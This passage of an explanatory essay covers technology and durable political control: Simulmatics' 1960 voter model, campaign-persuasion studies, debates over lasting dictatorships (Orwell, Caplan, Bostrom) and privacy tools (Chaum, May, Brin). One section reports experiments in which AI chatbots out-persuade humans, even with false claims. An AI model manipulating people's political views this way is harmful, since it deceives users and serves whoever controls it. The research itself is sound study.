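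Wiener quoted the article at length in the 1954 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use the machine to control everyone else, though he thought it was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. Leaders might also control people without the machine, using political methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had designed them. He thought groups of American and Soviet officials were already making policy in this way.

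Wiener thought people were protected for the time being because machines could not account for the variety of human behaviour. In his view, a machine could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. Prediction would therefore work best alongside the schools and newspapers Russell described, since people with the same education and news are easier to predict.

### Simulating the voters of 1960

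In 1959 a group of American social scientists and businessmen founded the Simulmatics Corporation to predict human behaviour by computer. The following year it built a model of the electorate for supporters of John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign. According to History News Network, a team led by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool used election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018) reports that the surveys covered more than 100,000 voters.

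The team sorted these people into 480 types by characteristics such as region, religion, party, race, sex and income. It also sorted the survey questions into 52 clusters, each on one issue or political attitude. For each combination of type and cluster, the computer stored how many people were in favour, against or undecided. Many of the 24,960 combinations had small counts, because the average type had only about 208 of the 100,000 respondents and no survey asked about every issue.

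Because few states had enough respondents to study separately, the researchers estimated how many people of each type lived in each state, and assumed that people of the same type would vote alike in every state of a region. They could then change an assumption and add up the results.

The campaign's main question was how much Kennedy's Catholicism would hurt him. Suppose 60% of one type of Protestant Democrat would normally vote for their party's candidate, but a fifth of those voters said they would never support a Catholic. If religion dominated the campaign, the model would predict that 48% of this type would vote for Kennedy. It would also count some Catholic Republicans as Kennedy voters. Adding up the types in a state gave the state's forecast.

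In August the company reported that "the net worst has been done", meaning that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion. It said further attacks might help him by winning over Catholics and people who disliked prejudice, many of whom lived in large states. On 12 September Kennedy confronted the issue in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston.

The forecasts were fairly good. Outside the South, the correlation between the simulated and actual results by state was about 0.8, although the surveys behind the simulation were at least two years old. This is evidence that the model could predict votes, but not that it changed any. Newspapers called it Kennedy's secret weapon, which the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN* describes as an exaggeration. Digital Trends quotes the journalist Thomas Morgan, who wrote in 1961 that the simulation had at most encouraged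 advisers who already favoured its conclusions.

Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970, but the historian Jill Lepore traces today's automated politics to the data methods of the late 1950s, according to Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of 'the artificial state'*. In a competitive election, a model of voters may even make politicians more responsive, because both parties can buy one and use it to learn what voters dislike. In a dictatorship, only the ruler might have the model, and could use it to find out how much people will tolerate.

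### Brzezinski's controlling elite

In *Between Two Ages* (1970), the political scientist Zbigniew Brzezinski, later President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, expected technology to produce a more controlled society. He described an elite that would base its claim to power on "allegedly superior scientific know-how" and would not feel bound by liberal values. This elite would use the latest techniques to influence the public and keep people under close surveillance.

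This forecast combines technocracy with propaganda, but either could exist without the other. A president with no scientific training can hire people who know how to persuade, as Kennedy's supporters did. The forecast depends on how well the persuasion techniques work, whether scientists or politicians are in charge.

For a long time, there was little evidence that election campaigns worked well. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In a typical experiment, a campaign wrote to, telephoned or visited a randomly chosen group of voters, and researchers compared them with voters the campaign had not contacted. The best estimate was that contact had, on average, zero effect on which candidate people chose in a general election.

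Campaigns did sometimes change opinions months before an election, but the effect had faded by polling day. They were also more persuasive when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and they had identified in advance which voters would care about it. Most American voters in a general election already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides, so these results may understate how much a government could sway opinion if it silenced its opponents.

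### Chatbots as persuaders

AI chatbots have much larger effects, at least at first. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved about 12 points further towards its position than a control group did.

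Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But tailoring the conversation to the participant's views or background added only about 0.4 points. This counts against the idea that a propagandist needs a detailed file on each person, although the files could still help a government choose whom to contact. The models did best when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Storytelling helped less, and appeals to the participant's moral values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive.

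*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with people in 18,978 conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved views by 6.9 points, compared with about 13 for AI. None of the 275 people tested was reliably better than the models.

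The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words a reply, against 54 for the debaters, and replied in under a second. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could also barely tell when a persuader's claims were false, so a propagandist gains little by being accurate.

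AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. In its comparison of AI with professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

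These results do not show who would gain power. Large companies and governments could replace their human persuaders with models, and the companies that build the best models could decide which causes those models argue for. But in the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small, freely available model at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Small campaigns could use such a model too, unless the government or the owners of the main messaging services kept them from reaching the public.

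### From a survey answer to consent

The effects of a single conversation mostly wear off. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, participants who had talked to an AI model were not detectably more generous.

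Even a short-lived effect could decide a close election if one side reached enough people just before the vote. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But to stay in power this way, a party would have to persuade voters again at every election, and its opponents could use the same models.

A government might do better by talking to people regularly. Suppose that each conversation moves someone 13 points toward the government's position, that 40% of the effect remains a month later, and that the effects of separate conversations add up. With one conversation a month, the person would eventually be about 22 points closer to the government's position just after each conversation and about 9 points closer just before the next. Nobody has shown that the effects do add up. People might lose interest, and few would spend 14 minutes a month discussing policy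 with a government chatbot unless somebody paid or forced them. A general-purpose assistant that people already used every day would not need to pay or force them to talk to it.

Rulers also need people to keep supporting them when prices rise or a war goes badly. Participants in these experiments changed their answers about policies that mostly did not affect them that day. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot could persuade hungry people that their government was feeding them, or persuade soldiers to fire on a crowd.

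Propaganda can help a government even when it does not increase public support. In *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), Haifeng Huang found that Chinese university students with more exposure to official political education were no more satisfied with the system of government, but they thought the government was better able to keep order and were less willing to take part in protests. A ruler may therefore not need to make people more satisfied with the government if each of them expects everyone else to obey.

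## Whether a technological dictatorship could last

A government can last for years if each of its subjects expects the others to obey, but many governments that looked secure have fallen. Some writers asked whether technology could keep a government in power permanently. This would be an example of lock-in, where a state of affairs, such as a regime or its values, persists indefinitely because nothing is left that could change it. These writers were mostly thinking of totalitarian governments, which try to control all of social life, including private belief, and tolerate no independent organisation.

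In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the main character reads a forbidden book that lists four ways in which a ruling group can fall:

1. A foreign power conquers it.
2. It governs so badly that the masses revolt.
3. It allows a strong and discontented middle group to form.
4. It loses its self-confidence and its willingness to govern.

According to Goldstein's book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, a ruling class would stay in power permanently if it could guard against foreign conquest, popular revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and the loss of its own confidence and will to govern. The book says the ruling class's own state of mind ultimately matters most. A Party official later claims to have helped write the book, so its views are not simply Orwell's. Snowdon (2024), in *An introduction to Nineteen Eighty-Four*, argues that Orwell was too pessimistic about the decline of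 liberalism and too sure that totalitarianism would win.

### Conquest from outside

In the novel, atomic bombs help to protect rulers from conquest, much as Orwell had predicted in 1945.

Foreign armies ended some of the worst regimes of the twentieth century. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in under four years, until Vietnam invaded. The American economist Bryan Caplan discussed Nazi Germany in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argued that only military defeat could have removed the Nazis, who faced no serious opposition at home. Hitler's generals wanted a less aggressive policy than he did, so he could probably have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. (Some officers did nearly kill him with a bomb in July 1944, but by then Germany was losing.)

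Nuclear weapons seem to give real dictators much the same protection. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and has had nuclear weapons since 2006. Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya had none, and foreign forces helped overthrow both.

In *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), Russell argued that scientific dictatorships, which use modern science to rule without popular support, would "perish through not being sufficiently scientific". He thought war was their main weakness. If two countries had equal resources and only one allowed its people liberty, he expected that country to soon have better weapons, because dictators cannot leave scientists alone. Hitler drove out Jewish physicists, some of whom then worked on the American atomic bomb. Stalin imposed the theories of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Russell expected Soviet harvests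 to suffer.

Russell predicted that within fifteen years Soviet military technology would be markedly worse than the West's. He was wrong. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, and by the late 1960s it was catching up with the United States in long-range missiles. Stalin had let his nuclear physicists work because he needed the bomb. The country later fell behind in computers, but by then it had thousands of nuclear warheads, and nobody tried to conquer it. A dictatorship with nuclear weapons can therefore fall far behind in science without much risk of invasion.

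### Mass revolt

Russell thought that modern weapons had made popular uprisings impossible. He wrote that a government that distributes the food has absolute power as long as the police and the army stay loyal, and that it can buy their loyalty with a better standard of living. This gets easier as everyone else gets poorer. If a soldier earns twice as much as a labourer and the government halves the labourer's pay, the soldier then earns four times as much, at no extra cost to the government, and has more to lose by joining a revolt. Russell did not consider that soldiers might have parents who were labourers, which could weaken their loyalty to the government.

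The forbidden book in Orwell's novel claims that the masses never revolt merely because they are oppressed, and that they don't even know they are oppressed if they have nothing to compare their lives with.

Caplan drew a similar conclusion from the history of communism. Stalin and Mao were secure while millions of their subjects starved, and reform came later, when conditions were better. He therefore doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian regimes last longer, although it would make dissidents easier to catch. After Stalin's death, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. Church had feared that the National Security Agency's equipment would leave Americans no way to fight a dictator, but in Caplan's view a totalitarian dictator would be safe from the public without it.

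Poland is a difficulty for this view. In the summer of 1980 the government raised meat prices, and the resulting strikes led to Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. The government banned it under martial law but had to negotiate with it in 1989, and then lost an election to it. But Poland had a powerful Catholic Church and mostly private farms, so its people already had ways to organise that Stalin's subjects lacked. Its rulers, like those in Leipzig in 1989, were also no longer willing to kill on the scale that might have kept them in power, and mass revolt is more dangerous to a regime that has softened in this way.

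### Ambitious insiders

Dictators have lost power to their own colleagues more often than to the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them in coups. Popular uprisings and public pressure for democracy removed about a fifth.

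Russell thought that dictators could not escape this danger without creating another. They risk a palace revolution if they encourage initiative among the people near the top. In the late Roman Empire, for example, a successful general could make himself emperor, so emperors had a reason to kill successful generals. But if dictators discourage initiative, the government will treat new ideas as heresy and adapt badly when circumstances change.

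In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party uses telescreens to watch its own members at home for disloyalty. But the official in charge of such surveillance learns his rivals' secrets. Stalin had two heads of his secret police shot, Genrikh Yagoda in 1938 and Nikolai Yezhov in 1940. After Stalin died in 1953, the other leaders feared Yezhov's successor, Lavrentiy Beria, so much that they arrested him within four months and had him shot in December. Better surveillance would make such an official more useful to a dictator and also more dangerous.

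A coup also does not necessarily harm the ruling group. In October 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him peacefully, and the Communist Party stayed in power for almost 27 more years. Rivalry among insiders makes an individual ruler's position fragile, but being able to replace its leader without a war may make a party more entrenched.

### Why successors soften

Caplan wrote mainly about rulers losing their will. In a 2005 Econlib preview of his chapter, he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by accident. If by accident, future dictators could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

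Caplan argued that these regimes were stable while their leaders were committed to them, but could not ensure that the next leader would be equally committed. After Stalin's death, Khrushchev released most of the forced labourers and killed far fewer people. He let Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work and told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised believers at home and abroad. The leaders who removed Khrushchev stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. In 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping let peasants farm for themselves and allowed more private business soon after Mao died in 1976.

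Caplan thought this softening happened mainly because freer countries existed. People there were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials were the most likely to notice because they travelled and read foreign reports. A totalitarian regime can keep its future leaders from seeing this by cutting itself off, as Albania and North Korea did, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind.

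He rejected the idea that the communist systems had simply stopped working, and argued that the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union by considering only hardliners for general secretary in 1985. That is probably too strong, because the price of oil, the country's main export, roughly halved in 1986, and by 1991 the government could barely pay for imported grain. But a regime can survive worse, as North Korea's did in the 1990s, when a famine killed hundreds of thousands of people and the Kims stayed in power.

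The Soviet case supports Caplan's doubts about surveillance. Gorbachev's most important patron was Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for fifteen years before he became the country's leader in 1982. No one in the Soviet Union had better access to secret files, yet Andropov promoted Gorbachev, who later ended the party's rule.

North Korea is evidence against Caplan's explanation. Power passed from Kim Il-sung to his son in 1994 and to his grandson, Kim Jong-un, in 2011. Kim Jong-un had gone to school in Switzerland and seen how much richer it was, yet he did not liberalise. Perhaps a hereditary ruler has too much to lose from reform.

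A dictator's death also rarely brings down the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases. This is compatible with Caplan's account, which concerns how totalitarian a government is. China's Communist Party became much less totalitarian after 1976 but has now ruled for 77 years, so an elite can entrench itself without keeping its original methods.

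### Immortal leaders and loyal heirs

Caplan discussed two technological solutions to the problem of succession. He thought Stalin and Mao might still be in power today if medicine had been good enough. A government might also use brain scans to find secret sceptics in the party, or genetic tests to exclude people inclined to think critically. Eventually it might breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages.

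A ruler who never aged could still die in a coup or an accident. Longer life might even make coups more likely, since ambitious colleagues could no longer expect to outlive the ruler and would have less reason to wait.

Screening would have to be extremely accurate to keep sceptics out of the leadership for a thousand years. Suppose a fifth of the candidates for leader are secret sceptics, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly rejects 10% of the loyal candidates. Of every 100 candidates, 2 sceptics and 72 loyal people pass, so each new leader has about a 2.7% chance of being a sceptic. If the regime changes leaders every 20 years, it will have 50 in a thousand years, and the chance that at least one is a sceptic is about 75%. To reduce that chance to 10%, the test would have to catch more than 99% of sceptics. A leader who was loyal when tested might also change his mind later.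 However, one sceptic might not be enough to end the regime, as Khrushchev's case shows.

No existing genetic test or brain scan comes close to reliably revealing a person's political views. Twin studies suggest that genes influence these views, but the influence seems to be spread over a great many genes, so a DNA test is a poor predictor of what one person believes. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that people heard or imagined. But they first had to scan each person for about 16 hours, and people could defeat the method by thinking about something else.

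### A world with no outside

Russell did not believe that a scientific dictatorship would last "unless (but this proviso is important) it can become world-wide". If no free country were left, nobody could overtake it in weapons. Russell still wanted a world government, because he thought war could not be abolished without one, but he also wanted power to be diffused.

Caplan added that a world government would remove the comparison with other countries that had demoralised communist officials. Such a government could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might help the regime survive, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian states, as in Orwell's novel, could be in much the same position, because each would be as miserable as the others. But if one broke up, a new country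 might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classed a "repressive totalitarian global regime" as an existential risk if it was stable and allowed only a tiny part of the good things that a technologically advanced future could contain. He defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be terrible but would not qualify, because humanity could recover. Bostrom suggested that mistaken religious or ethical convictions might motivate a stable repressive regime. The philosopher Toby Ord later called such a future an "enforced unrecoverable dystopia", according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*.

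Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes. It could be a democratic world republic or a machine as well as a dictatorship. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies could challenge it.

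Bostrom thought a good singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of cooperation. But if it went bad, nobody could emigrate or invade, and there would be no better-run country to copy. He thought surveillance and mind control might make a singleton "perpetually stable", and cryptography might make a highly centralised one harder to create. A singleton can by definition defeat every threat to its supremacy, so the concept is not evidence that any real government could.

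Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy but might later decay into totalitarianism, with no free country left outside it. Bostrom also thought that one country might conquer the rest after a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, but Caplan thought that modern communications would spread any such breakthrough too quickly for that to happen.

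The fall of the Qin dynasty suggests that removing rivals is not enough to keep a regime in power. In 221 BC the king of Qin conquered the last of the rival Chinese states, took the title of First Emperor, and declared that his dynasty would last ten thousand generations. He also sent men to look for a drug that would keep him alive, but he died in 210 BC. According to the historian Sima Qian, a eunuch and the chief minister then forged his instructions to put a weaker son on the throne. Peasants rebelled the next year, and by 206 BC the dynasty was gone. The Qin had no modern surveillance or weapons, but neither reliably protects rulers from insiders, who caused much of the damage in this case.

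### Where the 5% comes from

Caplan put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. He also gave estimates for particular circumstances:

| If, during the next thousand years... | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| the number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to decide how to use it | 3% |
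| the same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| the number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan's estimate depends heavily on whether a world government forms. If the chance is 25% with a single country and close to zero otherwise, an overall figure of 5% implies about a one in five chance that the world will unite, though Caplan did not state this figure. He thought that unification was unlikely soon but could happen gradually, as it had in Europe, especially if people came to believe that only a world government could deal with dangers such as climate change.

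Caplan did not derive the 25% from data or a model. He had only a few regimes to study, and he counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one observation. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year would last a century on average, but would have only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07%. A world government might manage this if it removed most of the causes of collapse, but there has never been one to study.

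Caplan called the estimate guesswork and gave it mainly so that people could compare risks and revise their views consistently. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that readers who feared for their own futures because of his chapter were taking him too seriously. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, later estimated the chance of stable totalitarianism at under 1% over roughly the next century, based mainly on what advanced AI might do. The two estimates cover different periods and different routes to power, so they do not directly conflict.

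### Hayek and the planner's computer

A government with total control would have to manage everything itself. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could do this well, because much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or which lorry is returning half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date.

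Hayek thought prices solved the problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without needing to know why. A planner who abolished markets would have to find out who could most easily do without tin, and then order them to use less.

In 1967 the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could now solve the planner's equations. By one common estimate, the Soviet economy had about 12 million kinds of product. A standard method of finding the best plan would take about 6 × 10²⁴ steps for that many products, since the number of steps grows roughly as the number of products to the power 3.5. One of the fastest computers of 1970, at 10 million steps a second, would have needed about 19 billion years. A supercomputer of the 2020s, at 10¹⁸ steps a second, would need about 70 days, and planners could use shortcuts to reduce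 that.

Computers can also collect some of the knowledge scattered across an economy. Card payments show what people bought within seconds, and sensors can report which machines are idle. But a record of purchases does not show what people would have paid for a product that nobody made. The manager of an idle machine may know that it breaks down in damp weather but have no reason to tell the planner. Large retailers plan the movement of millions of products by computer, but they rely on prices that other companies and customers helped to set.

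Better computing therefore solves part of the problem Hayek described. The rest of his argument implies that dictatorships will be poor, but poor dictatorships can last for a long time. Inefficiency endangers rulers mainly when foreign rivals overtake them or when their own officials notice that people elsewhere live better. A world government would face neither danger, though it would still need to produce enough to feed its soldiers.

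### Telling the ruler the truth

Dictators also make mistakes because people are afraid to give them bad news. In 1958 Chinese officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government took grain from villages as if the reports were true. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, and Mao dismissed him. The resulting famine killed about 30 million people, by the estimate Caplan uses.

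Technology can help a ruler check reports like these. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of nighttime light. He estimated that autocracies overstated their yearly growth by about 35%. A ruler could use the same method to catch lying governors, and can now use satellites to estimate harvests too.

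Rulers can ignore accurate information. In June 1941 Stalin's security chief sent him a warning from an agent in German air force headquarters that an attack was imminent. Stalin dismissed it with an obscenity, and the Germans invaded five days later. A computer could have delivered the same warning without fear, but its programmers would have known what Stalin wanted to hear and might have designed it to tell him that.

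Opinions are harder to measure than harvests, and surveillance can make people hide them. When people keep quiet, as Karpa found they did in Kazakhstan, a ruler is less able to tell which of them are loyal. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, whose secret police were among the most feared in Europe, called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that he had public support. The crowd began to boo him on live television, and he was executed four days later.

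## Technologies expected to weaken elites

Ceaușescu's live broadcast showed viewers all over Romania that other people opposed him too. Many writers expected new technology to produce such moments regularly. They thought it would help people keep secrets from their rulers, publish what those rulers wanted to suppress, or watch the rulers as closely as the rulers watched everyone else.

This is the dependence argument in reverse. People had needed publishers, banks and police forces, all of which a government could control, and machines might reduce that need.

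### Cheap publishing

If no publisher would print a Soviet author's work, the author could ask a friend to type it with carbon paper, making perhaps five copies at a time. If ten people read each copy, reaching 100,000 readers took 2,000 typings, and every typist risked arrest. On a computer network, one person can send the text to all 100,000 readers.

Ithiel de Sola Pool, who had led the simulation of American voters in 1960, predicted in *Technologies of Freedom* (1983) that networked computers would be "the printing presses of the twenty-first century" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Ithiel de Sola Pool’s “Technologies of Freedom” Turns 30*, 2013). He expected separate national networks to connect with one another and carry news, films, money and petitions. He thought electronic technology was "conducive to freedom" because far more people would be able to publish, and that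 only political errors could spoil this.

Pool most feared that if newspapers moved onto wires and airwaves, the government might begin to regulate them as it regulated broadcasters (Ronfeldt, 1992, *Cyberocracy Is Coming*). American law let anyone print without a licence and made telephone companies serve everybody on equal terms, but it let the government choose who could broadcast. Pool therefore wanted the law to let anyone publish at will and to punish offences only afterwards. He also wanted companies that carried messages to ignore their content, and he wanted to prevent anyone from using a bottleneck in the network to extend their control.

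Robinson (1984), in *Book Review*, replied that regulation had not spread in this way. Companies had owned both newspapers and broadcasting stations for fifty years, yet the rules for broadcasters had not reached the newspapers. American courts had even given the press more protection while television was growing. Later events supported Robinson, as the Supreme Court in 1997 gave speech on the internet the same strong protection as print. But Pool had rested his hopes on the First Amendment and on courts that took it seriously, which most dictatorships lack.

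George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of the 1980s, argued in a passage quoted by Ronfeldt that communist governments would fall behind if they stifled the new technology and would risk their monopoly of information if they allowed it. The Soviet Union fits the first half of this argument quite well, since it kept photocopiers under guard and fell behind in computers. However, the argument assumes that computers cannot help a government's factories without also helping its critics.

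### Proving something without saying who you are

Publishing is of limited use to people the police can trace. The American cryptographer David Chaum wanted to make tracing impossible, even where the law allowed it. In *Security Without Identification*, Chaum (1985) observed that organisations could combine their records because they all knew a person by the same name or number. He proposed that each person use a different number with every organisation and carry a small computer to keep track of the numbers.

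The difficulty is that organisations rely on one another's records. A car-hire firm needs to know that a customer has passed a driving test. Chaum explained his solution with paper envelopes:

1. The driver writes several random numbers on a slip of paper, one for each organisation. The licensing office will know the driver only as 523, and the car-hire firm only as 965.
2. The driver seals the slip and a sheet of carbon paper in an envelope with a window that shows only 523.
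3. The licensing office stamps a repeating pattern, which means "passed the test", all over the outside. The carbon paper copies the pattern onto the whole slip.
4. The driver moves the slip to a new envelope, whose window shows only 965 and the bit of pattern next to it.
5. The firm can see that 965 has passed the test, but it cannot see 523. Even if the office and the firm compare all their files, they will find no number in common.

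A dishonest driver might prepare two slips and pose as two people. To prevent this, an organisation would check thumbprints and stamp only one slip per person. It would not see the numbers on the slip, so it could not connect the thumbprint with anything else.

Chaum's computerised payment system uses arithmetic in place of the envelope. In an example with small numbers, a bank announces the number 33 and the power 3, and keeps the power 7 secret. Everyone works with remainders after dividing by 33. A customer wants the bank to sign a digital banknote numbered 5 without seeing that number. The customer picks a random number, say 2, cubes it to get 8, and multiplies by 5 to get 40. The customer then sends the bank the remainder, 7.

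The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account, raises 7 to its secret power, and sends back the remainder, 28. The customer divides by 2 to remove the random number and gets 14, which is the bank's signature on note 5. A shop can check the signature by cubing 14, because 2,744 divided by 33 leaves 5. When the shop deposits the note, the bank knows it signed the note, but at the time it saw only a 7, which could have hidden a different note if the customer had picked a different random number. The bank keeps a list of the notes it has accepted, so nobody can spend a copy. Real systems would use numbers about 200 digits long.

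Encryption of this kind protects people much more firmly than the privacy laws of the 1970s, which had a loophole for "routine" uses. Under Chaum's scheme, organisations could not link a person's numbers even if they all worked together and had unlimited computing power. If the railway in the anonymous leaflets example had used the scheme, the police would have had three lists of ticket buyers and no way to connect them. The scheme would also have defeated the payment system that Armer's group designed for an imaginary KGB.

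The protection fails if an organisation also asks for a name and address, or if a camera photographs the customer, and a government can require either. Chaum's scheme also gives some power to whoever runs it. As a way to punish fraud, he suggested that central clearing houses could regularly issue "no serious abuse" credentials, and that other organisations might refuse to serve anyone without one. A dictator who controlled the clearing houses could shut people out of ordinary life, even without being able to read their records.

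Chaum warned that the first large payment systems would be hard to change later and might affect democracy. He founded DigiCash to sell untraceable electronic money, but the company went bankrupt in 1998. Most shoppers were content with credit cards, and banks had little reason to give up payment records.

### May's programme

Timothy May, a physicist who had worked at Intel, saw cryptography as a way to escape from government. His *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, first handed out at a cryptography conference in 1988, predicted that people would soon trade and make contracts over networks without learning each other's legal names, and would judge one another by reputation. It also predicted that governments would lose much of their ability to tax, regulate trade and keep secrets, just as printing had weakened the medieval guilds.

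Chaum wanted to let ordinary people and organisations protect themselves from each other, and he designed his digital money so that a person who paid a bribe could later expose whoever took it. May accepted that his version would help criminals. He wrote that many of the government's objections would be valid, and that there might even be "abhorrent markets for assassinations and extortion", but he thought nobody could stop it. Elon University quotes him as saying in the 1990s that "long-term, this stuff nukes tax collection".

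So far this has not happened. Taxes were about a third of GDP in the average rich country in 1990, and they still are. Governments can still tax wages, which employers report, and houses, which encryption cannot hide. May was right that anonymous markets would appear. The best known, Silk Road, sold drugs for bitcoin from 2011, but in 2013 the FBI arrested its founder, who had once advertised the site under a name that investigators linked to his personal email address.

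Encrypted messaging has spread much further than untraceable money. In 2016 WhatsApp began to encrypt the messages of its billion users so that even the company could not read them. This blocks the kind of mass listening that Weizenbaum feared, though the company can still see who contacts whom. Governments can also pressure the companies. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and in February Apple withdrew its strongest protection for cloud storage from British users instead of creating that access.

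Encryption may protect dissidents from arrest, but it also hides what rulers say from the public and may protect them from inquiries. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed air strikes on Yemen in a group on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with some messages set to disappear. The public found out only because an official had added a journalist to the group by mistake.

### Brin's two cities

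David Brin preferred to reduce secrecy for both the authorities and the public. "The Challenge of an Open Society", the opening chapter of his book *The Transparent Society* (1998), describes two future cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can look through any public camera, and there are cameras in the police station and even in the control room. An officer who arrests a shoplifter in the second city follows the rules carefully because strangers may be watching.

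Brin thought the only choices were cameras controlled by elites or cameras available to everyone. Cameras were getting smaller and cheaper, and he expected the rich and powerful to have them whether or not the law allowed it. A ban would only stop ordinary people from using them. Under his "reciprocal transparency", the public would be able to inspect all of government, as Bentham had proposed for prisons.

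The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that the same information benefits the powerful more than the less powerful. In his example, a police officer who demands someone's identification can use it to search databases, open a file or add the person to a watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification too, but can do very little with it.

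Schneier compared a person's existing power to an exponent that determines how much new information is worth to them. Suppose a citizen's exponent is 1 and an officer's is 2. If each knows 10 facts about the other, those facts are worth 10 to the citizen and 100 to the officer. If each learns 10 more, the values rise to 20 and 400, so equal disclosure widens the gap. Schneier concluded that governments, but not citizens, should have to be open.

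His best example of the difference a recording can make is the case of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom police arrested over a shooting in New York in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective swore that he had never questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury.

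Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, replied that Schneier's exponent also applies to secrets, so the powerful also gain most from a society where everyone can hide things. He argued that weak people can raise their exponent by joining unions and campaign groups, and can set one elite against another, such as regulators against companies. Brin also asked who would decide which people were powerful enough to deserve scrutiny. He expected elites to write that rule and exploit its exceptions, and he challenged Schneier to name one time when elites had let anyone take away their ability to watch others.

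There are a few partial examples, such as the law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records after Snowden's disclosures. But Brin's point about pooling power is a good answer to Schneier only in countries with independent courts and campaign groups, which dictatorships don't tolerate. His second city depends on the public already being able to force the government to put cameras in its police stations, so transparency may be better at preserving accountability than at creating it.

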